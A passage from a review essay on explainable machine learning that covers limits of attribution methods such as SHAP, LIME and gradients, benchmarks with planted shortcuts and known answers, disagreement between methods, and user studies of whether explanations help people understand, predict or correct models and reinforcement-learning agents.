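The negative results all use the same construction. Given any finite sample of other inputs, we can alter the function where the sample has no points until the function has the required explanation. For gradients, a tiny change around x is enough. The construction also works for SHAP values, even though they depend on outputs far from x. Apart from the overall average, they use only points that share at least one exact feature value with x, and a random sample of continuous data contains no such points. A deep tree can therefore match the output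 at every sampled point, using a small leaf for each, and still produce the required SHAP values.

SHAP can fail in this way even for additive models, where each feature's SHAP value is exactly how far that feature's curve at x is above or below the curve's average. If the curve can be a tree of any depth, its height at one point doesn't constrain its height elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in these cases, provided that the anchors don't overlap.

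A known limit on a tree's depth makes explanations informative because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't fit arbitrarily many points independently. In practice the limit helps only if it is low, because the proof relies on samples with more points than the tree has leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, but a tree of depth 30 can have about a billion.

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative for a different reason. Such an anchor guarantees the same decision everywhere its rule applies, and a nearest counterfactual guarantees it everywhere closer to x than the counterfactual. The usual anchor algorithm estimates precision from samples, so it can't give this guarantee. Exact solvers can find the nearest counterfactual for linear models and some others, so Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that practical counterfactual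 methods rely on heuristic search and can't give the guarantee either.

The result for gradients is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proposition once that proposition is corrected. They prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. A constant function and a function that is flat at x but has a bump nearby both have a gradient of zero at x, so the gradient can't be used to distinguish them over any fixed range that contains the bump. The proposition as printed uses one range for all models, which requires a limit on how fast the models' slopes can change.

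The definition is strict in that it gives no credit to an explanation that makes some behaviour very unlikely without excluding it. An engineer who has trained many similar networks may reasonably expect the output to change smoothly, and so learn a good deal from a gradient without being able to prove anything. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, and say that explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data.

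### Ranking features across equally accurate models

A retrained model may predict as well as the original while relying on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can simultaneously agree with each model's own attributions, stay the same for all the models, and put every pair of features in order.

The four-line proof assumes that, for some pair of features, the first is more important in one model and the second is more important in another. A fixed ranking must put one feature above the other, so it cannot match both models. The bank's formula and the version that uses the postcode in place of income meet this assumption. They give every real applicant the same score, but the average absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for income and 0 for the postcode in the bank's formula, and the reverse in the other version.

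A proof checker has verified the theorem, but nearly all its content is in the assumption, which doesn't mention accuracy. A further theorem makes the connection to accuracy. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives a second model with the same expected error and the two importances exchanged. Caraker and colleagues also claim that such reversals are inevitable whenever features are correlated, but their proof of this also requires the features to be interchangeable, and correlated features often aren't. In their test on Lending Club loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order of importance never changed, because age was about three times as important. The swapping argument doesn't use correlation, so it applies equally to two independent features with identical effects.

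Reversals in the ranking of correlated features are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature. In a simulation with five related kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason for the refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

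One paper recommends averaging SHAP values over many models and reporting ties. For two nearly identical measurements of breast tumours, the SHAP ranking reversed at a rate of 44.8% with single models and 29.8% with averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so this may only reflect averaging the same ones each time.

An average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An applicant refused by one model needs to know what that model did, and the theorem does not rule out an explanation that is faithful to that model. But if a scientist ranks risk factors using a single model, the theorem undermines the expectation that others will find the same order.

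### Should models be readable by design?

The case that Rudin makes for readable models in high-stakes settings combines several claims, and some have better support than others.

One premise is that explanations of black boxes are unreliable. The theorems support this for a recipient who knows little about the model and uses an attribution to predict what it would do on other inputs. They are much less restrictive for a bank's own staff or an auditor with full access, who may know that the model is a shallow tree and can run it on any input. They also don't apply to explanations that come with a guarantee, such as a proof that a low income is enough to ensure refusal. So the premise is true of many explanations that applicants receive, but not of post hoc explanation in general.

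The positive results support Rudin most clearly when the model is simple enough to read. If an explanation can be trusted only when the model is known to be simple, it is hard to justify explaining a tree with eight leaves instead of publishing it. But the condition for gradients is that the slope changes slowly, and a network with thousands of features could meet it and still be too complex for anyone to read.

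The proposal also depends on readable models being accurate enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and that most people never try to build a readable alternative. Since many models can be equally accurate, one of them may be simple, but this is not guaranteed. The choice of logistic regression in the pneumonia project suggests that some loss of accuracy can be worth accepting, but developers have to measure the loss for each task.

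A readable model is supposed to show people how it actually reaches its decisions, but it can do so only if it is small enough to follow and its owner publishes it. If the bank published its loan formula, anyone could see which formula it had chosen, and the question about renters would be answered at once. But the bank could still have chosen the equally accurate formula with the postcode and given different reasons for the same decisions.

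Rudin's most serious objection is that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* gives an example from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with another company's secret model. This example is an argument against relying on secret models, but showing that explanations make matters worse would require evidence that people accept bad models because an explanation reassures them. The husky experiment suggests the opposite, since fewer students trusted the bad classifier after seeing LIME's explanations.

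Rudin's advice is for people who are about to build a model. An auditor examining a model already in use can recommend replacing it, but must first find out what it does. If the auditor can run the model, the theorems are a reason to test the effect of specific changes to the input rather than rely on attributions.

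## Do explanations name the right features when the answer is known?

Researchers also test explanation methods on models where they know the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that this answer can be either the features that determine the outcome in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. If income determines who repays a loan but the bank's model uses the postcode instead, a faithful explanation of the model will name the postcode. A test that uses income as the right answer will mark that explanation as wrong.

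### Models built by hand

Building a model by hand is the surest way to know what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks this way, each with one type of behaviour, and ran common attribution methods on them. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the methods. Shapley sampling averages each feature's contribution over random orders of adding the features.

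| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel | Features that interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |

Every method handled weighted sums well. Most did worse when one feature could cancel another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. KernelSHAP's errors are more likely to come from too few samples than from the linear surrogate that Lee and colleagues blame, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it covers all the coalitions.

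The tests also exposed a software bug. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. When the researchers followed the instructions in the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to zero.

Handmade networks may behave differently from trained ones. For features that cancel, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handmade networks but 0.060 on trained ones. The tests also depend on what counts as the right answer. Lee and colleagues mostly determined it by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0. In the loan model, replacing the approved applicant's income with 0 lowers the score by 0.7, while SHAP gives income 0.5 when it compares the applicant with a low-income renter. Both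 numbers are correct, but a test that took 0.7 as the right answer would count 0.5 as an error.

Two older benchmarks, XAI-Bench (2021) and OpenXAI (2022), generate artificial data and derive the correct attributions from the process that generated it. Lee and colleagues object that a trained model may not have learned to use the features as that process does. OpenXAI also includes real datasets, for which the correct attributions are unknown. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses only synthetic settings and acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real data.

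Researchers can also use a model that is readable by design, such as a linear regression, and compare the attributions with its weights. The weakness of this approach, as the table shows, is that a method can be perfect on weighted sums and fail on anything more complicated.

### Planted shortcuts

Nobody can specify the correct attribution for a large network that classifies photographs, so researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether explanations reveal it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in that data but has no real connection to the task.

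In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. They trained some networks on these pictures, others on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, and others on pictures without it. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. These networks had a 92% chance of ranking a dog picture above a cat picture on similar data, but only a 79% chance when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

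Five attribution methods failed to reflect this difference. In all three groups, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while its role in training (a useful clue or equally common in both classes) explained only 2% to 3%.

A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to use it as a clue. Clark and colleagues also describe the attributions as largely independent of the model, but their test can't establish that. They ignored the signs of the attributions, so they would have missed a map that marked the watermark as evidence for "dog" in only one group. They also didn't measure how much the watermark changed each output. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks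 appeared, so some of the importance assigned to the watermarks may have been faithful.

The results cast doubt on a famous success from 2019, when an attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark in a picture of a horse. The map might have highlighted the watermark regardless of what the network had learned. Still, it prompted the researchers to check the data, where they found the watermark mainly in one class.

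Lee and colleagues had more encouraging results with images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the shape, about 95% of the attribution in one type of network fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, that share dropped to about 50%. Attributions can therefore reflect what a network has learned, at least in simple images.

### Making sure that the model uses the shortcut

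In an earlier test with planted features, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some methods were more likely than others to give unimportant features too much credit. One weakness of such tests is that the network may ignore the planted feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a test in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds. The test's designers had assumed that the network must use the background, but it could do well using the animals alone.

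Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by assigning labels at random. They gave each photograph of two similar bird species one of two random labels, then altered part of every picture that had one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network could then do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%.

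Nearly all the attribution should then fall on the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% there, but a random map would have scored 40%, because the regions covered that much of the picture on average. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either as a clue.

The target of nearly 100% may be too strict for some alterations. Comparing a region with the rest of the picture makes it easier to judge whether the region has been brightened, so pixels outside it could also be relevant to a network's prediction. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without the rest of the picture.

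### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In practice, investigators often don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time.

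In images containing the tag, the maps revealed it. For hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. No method reliably revealed the blur.

For images without the tag, the researchers compared maps from normal and flawed networks. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed. But someone who has only the flawed network can't make this comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a hospital tag caused the difference.

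Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. Among people who saw one of three types of explanation but were not warned about shortcuts, it was 3, so the explanations lowered the rating but did not lead people to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, the median was 2 only for those using TCAV, which tests whether a model responds to a concept that the user specifies.

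Explanations are thus more useful for confirming a suspicion about a visible shortcut than for discovering an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that must use a known feature, and checking that the explanation method finds it, before explaining the real model.

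### Features that help without predicting

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the outcome and X₂ is a suppressor independent of Y. The model X₁ + X₂ predicts Y perfectly. Suppose Y and X₂ are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common.

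| X₂ | X₁ | Outcome Y | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

X₂ alone gives no information about Y, because both outcomes are equally common at every value of X₂. Yet in the first row, interventional SHAP gives X₂ a credit of 1 and X₁ a credit of 0, because X₁ is at its average. Conditional SHAP gives each 0.5. According to Haufe and colleagues, other methods that credit suppressors such as X₂ include LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data of this kind. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-feature problem mathematically.

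This credit is faithful to the model, because changing X₂ from 1 to −1 in the first row, with X₁ fixed, changes the output from 1 to −1. X₂ is thus a cause of the model's output. The credit misleads only someone who concludes that X₂ predicts the outcome. The breakfast in the diabetes example was a suppressor of this kind.

Haufe and colleagues argue that people usually do want to draw such conclusions. For example, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex because it discriminates, or because it is removing the influence of sex from another feature. Neither an attribution nor the weights of a readable model can show which is the case. In the example above, X₁ and X₂ both have a weight of 1.

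One remedy, called Pattern, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. It gives X₂ no credit, because X₂ and the output are unrelated. But in the loan example, it would credit the postcode, which is associated with the score although it isn't in the formula. Pattern therefore measures associations in the data and can't replace a test of what the model uses.

### Deleting features and watching the output

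For models trained on real data, researchers often use a deletion test, in which they remove the features an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output or accuracy changes. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score of this type, ranging from −1 to 1, that compares attributions with the changes in prediction when features are altered.

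Removing a feature means replacing its value, which can create inputs that never occur. If the bank's software has the error check for mismatched income and postcode, replacing the approved applicant's postcode lowers the score to 0, and the test counts the postcode as highly important. Interventional SHAP uses the same kind of inputs, so it could do well on the test because it shares the test's weakness. The Atari experiments likewise showed that the best saliency method can depend on what is used to cover the screen.

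Deletion tests can also miss features that matter. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 if either of two features is on. When both are on, removing one changes nothing, so whichever feature is removed first appears useless. A variant called ROAR retrains the model after each removal, which avoids unnatural inputs. But the retrained model may be just as accurate using another feature, as the bank's model would be if it used the postcode instead of income. An explanation that correctly named income would then fail the test.

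Deletion tests count suppressors as important. If we replace X₂ with its average of 0, the model's output becomes X₁, which is 0 in half the cases and no longer separates the two outcomes. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw because the test favors methods that credit a feature unrelated to the outcome. But the result is correct if the test is meant to measure faithfulness to the model.

Scores also vary a lot between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank-based faithfulness score on which random attributions get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine data with 11 correlated chemical features.

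### When methods disagree

Without a known answer, people often run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To judge agreement, they mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the feature scores could not be compared across methods.

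Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

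In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose which to rely on when the explanations disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, in 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that an explanation matched intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve them, and only 14% suggested measuring something such as fidelity to the model.

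Disagreement between two methods often doesn't show that either is wrong. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. We should expect this because the first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, while the second multiplies such a response by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

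Two explanations can both be right even when they give the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist described a refused loan where one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. If the applicant had never been bankrupt, the gradient would be positive because a bankruptcy would make refusal more likely, and the SHAP value would be negative because having no bankruptcies makes refusal less likely than average.

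When two methods estimate the same quantity, a disagreement between them reveals an error. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling should give the same values if they use the same baseline, so the gap between their errors in Lee and colleagues' test means that at least one was inaccurate. The same applies to two LIME runs that differ only in their random seed.

Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, because they may share a weakness, for example relying on unnatural inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users then don't have to choose between methods, but the training changes the model and doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful.

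### Estimating effects in the real world

In their review of business research, Wang and colleagues also tested whether attributions recover the real effects of variables. An earlier version covered 150 papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 63 of them drew conclusions about the data. Those 63 papers typically claimed that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most.

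Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features whose true effects they had chosen. They trained a neural network that predicted approvals with 86% accuracy, then compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions with the true effects. For one married applicant, SHAP gave marriage a negative value, although marriage made approval more likely. Over 100 applicants, LIME did better than SHAP, whose signs and rankings were no better than random numbers.

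Most of SHAP's failure occurs because, for a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average. If a feature is above its average as often as below it, the SHAP value has the same sign as the weight in only half of cases, even if the model is perfect. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average removes this problem, and it raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6.

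The correction is exact only for weighted sums. In the loan model, it turns the approved applicant's SHAP value of 0.30 for income into 0.30/0.5 = 0.6, but a high income adds 0.7 for homeowners like this applicant and 0.5 on average.

LIME also made errors that distance from the average doesn't explain, since its coefficients don't depend on that distance in this way. In 100 further simulations with up to 100 independent features, it got the sign right only about half the time when there were more than 20 features. A wider kernel and more samples improved LIME's accuracy in the loan simulation. Explanations were also better for more accurate networks, but the signs were sometimes wrong even for a nearly perfect network, because a network can predict well without using the features as the real process does.

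Both methods did worse when the features were correlated than when they were independent. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, and the "true" effect of marriage included this indirect benefit. An explanation of how the network uses the marriage entry alone would leave out that benefit.

Wang and colleagues also tried their corrections on real home loan applications from Boston. The signs of the SHAP values improved for all but two features. But the "true" effects came from another study's logistic regression, so this test measured agreement with a second model.

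*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar problem with signs inside a language model. For 116 internal features, the size of the SHAP values correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effect of changing each feature, but their signs did not reliably predict the direction of that effect. The weights of a linear classifier trained on the same features predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

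Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use SHAP and LIME only to suggest hypotheses about the world, and then to test those hypotheses by other means.

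## Do explanations help people understand, correct or contest decisions?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead its readers. Researchers measure what readers gain from explanations by giving people a task, such as predicting a model's output or finding a fault in it, and comparing how well they do with different explanations or none. The choice of task matters, because information that helps people predict a model's output can make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

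### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how accurately people predict a model's output, first without explanations and then with them. In one task, forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In the other, counterfactual simulation, they know the output for one input and predict the output for a changed version of it. For example, someone who knows that a bank approved a high-income homeowner, and has seen an explanation of that decision, predicts what the bank would have done if the same person rented.

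LIME improved both kinds of prediction for a model of tabular data. A method that shows users a similar example improved counterfactual simulation for both tabular data and text. Combining several kinds of explanation brought no clear gain, although users rated the combination among the best. In general, users' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with counterfactual simulation.

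Readable models of the kind Rudin recommends need testing too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some people saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded predictions.

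In the first two experiments, people who saw the two coefficients predicted the model's output best, while people who saw all eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. A linear model with eight features is small for machine learning, so publishing a formula may help only if it is very short.

Understanding the model better didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version.

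### Noticing that something is wrong

The same model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave a very high price to an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The exception was the experiment in which participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

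Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This fits their explanation, but such a direct warning would probably help people notice the problem regardless of why they had missed it.

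The participants in these experiments were members of the public. Data scientists might be expected to do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted which people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, and five used SHAP to explain boosted trees.

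Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. People could reach both conclusions without much help from an explanation. The other four problems were faults in the data, such as an age of 38 entered for a tenth of the high earners. Participants noticed these only 11 times out of a possible 44. One participant said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it" about the jump that the false ages had caused in the readable model's curve.

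On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The tools did not protect people from these faults, but the study had no group without either tool, so it does not show whether people would have found more or fewer faults on their own.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were just as willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

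Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores meant in charts of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Users of the readable model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. The two groups saw different charts for different models, though the models were nearly equally accurate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SHAP. More experienced participants tended to read the charts better and to be less willing to deploy the model.

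These results make the husky experiment look less typical, because people can recognize a patch of snow on sight but have to know what a SHAP value measures to understand it.

### Making decisions with a model's help

An explanation might help a doctor decide whether to accept a model's prediction by revealing that it rests on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged the likely causes, first in two cases without help and then in others with a model's predictions. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays as explanations of the predictions.

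| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, predictions and heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, predictions and heat maps | −9.1 |

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without a model. The heat maps may have reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by about two percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than with no model. Hospitals therefore can't rely on explanations of this kind to make a biased model safe.

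*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations made no significant difference. This is evidence against expecting explanations to help by default, though an average over so many tasks can hide cases where they do.

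### Working out an agent's goal

Knowing how an agent chose one action may not be enough to predict what it will do over a whole game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards: for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people game screens with explanations and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

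| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards predicted for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with it. The predicted rewards got the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. Confidence in individual answers was a useful guide to accuracy only for the video, where very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time and unconfident ones 31.2%. With the description of the next action, very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time.

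Accuracy also varied widely between goals. With predicted rewards, people identified the agent that tried to lose a life in 50.5% of cases but did little better than chance on the other three agents. This was probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the described action, they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but some of that accuracy came from a tendency to choose "survive", which they did in 144 of 400 cases.

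The task suits some methods better than others. SARFA marks what influenced a single action, but an agent could make the same move to the left for several different goals. People couldn't infer the goal from SARFA's maps, but the maps may still have been faithful. The video had an advantage because it showed more of the agent's behaviour. Towers and colleagues had no group that watched ordinary clips of play, so it is unclear how much it helped people to see a situation chosen for its similarity.

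### Describing and predicting an agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game, choosing which of four objects to attack in each of 14 situations. As explanations, one group saw saliency maps, another saw the agent's expected rewards divided by type, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

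Of the three groups with explanations, only the one that saw both kinds scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Overall, people who saw the rewards scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). The rewards also revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates, which included penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the rewards.

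Participants also had to predict the agent's target in each situation before they saw the explanation for it. More information did not reliably help them predict it. In three situations, the group with both kinds of explanation was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants said the amount of information confused them. In situations where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people need different explanations in different situations. This is plausible, but they found the pattern by looking back at 14 situations, not by testing a prediction made in advance.

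Counterfactual states, which are screens on which the agent would act differently, have had some success. Huber and colleagues tested their method, GANterfactual-RL, with three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. For each agent, participants saw five important moments from its games and were asked to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Participants who also saw counterfactual screens from GANterfactual-RL scored an average of 1.65 out of 3, compared with 1.18 for those who saw screens from an older method and 0.8 for those who saw no explanation.

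This difference is large, but the groups were not fully comparable. The researchers excluded 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual screens, which could not apply to people who were shown none. The agents also often failed to choose the intended action on the generated screens, especially those from the older method. People who saw the older method's screens still scored higher than those who saw none, so an explanation may draw attention to the right objects even when it is wrong about the agent.

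Although the explanations improved understanding, they made no significant difference when Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents would survive longer or score more points. The researchers suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. For example, a person may understand that one agent hunts ghosts and the other is cautious without knowing that the ghost hunter may score more.

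The explanations also did not make people more satisfied. The researchers tested only whether the GANterfactual-RL group was more satisfied than the group without explanations, and got p-values of 0.996 and 0.967. Values so close to 1 mean that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction, so the group with explanations seems to have been less satisfied, even though the explanations helped them.

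Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar gap between predicting an agent's actions and choosing the right agent. They compared RACCER, which finds counterfactual states that the agent can reach, with GANterfactual-RL. Participants studied ten explained states for each of two agents, then predicted the agents' actions in new states without explanations. Among the 121 people in the final analysis, the RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants also chose which agent to use if they wanted to save money or time. The RACCER group chose correctly in 53.17% of cases and the GANterfactual-RL group in 58.62%, when guessing would give 50%. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

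The largest benefit came from an explanation that nearly contained the answer. Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a small simulated world, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agents failed or took longer. They asked 70 people to choose what had changed from 16 possible answers. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. Some also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing a state in which the agent would have acted correctly.

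People with these pictures found the cause in 64.86% of cases, compared with 26.52% for people without them. They also reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took about the same time. So explanations can help a lot when someone has a specific fault to find. However, the researchers deliberately trained each agent on a single fixed layout, so a picture of what the agent expected would look much like that layout, and people could find the fault by comparing it with the changed room. A plain picture of the room before the change might have worked as well, but the study didn't test this.

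### What practitioners say

Most of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said that explanations had helped in a recent project, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately. Their goals included enhancing trust (58.8%) and debugging a model (52.9%).

Among respondents, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). Only 11.8% had run a user study.

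Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools that they misuse. Another reason for caution is that people's ratings in the experiments often didn't match their performance. Still, a developer may benefit in ways that a short experiment can't measure. Even explanations that are often wrong can be worth having if they lead someone to check the data.

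Research has concentrated on producing new methods. Of the 617 conference papers in the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies.

### Legal rights to an explanation

A person who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation for a different purpose than a developer does. They need to find out whether the decision used wrong information about them, broke a rule, or would have changed if some fact had been different.

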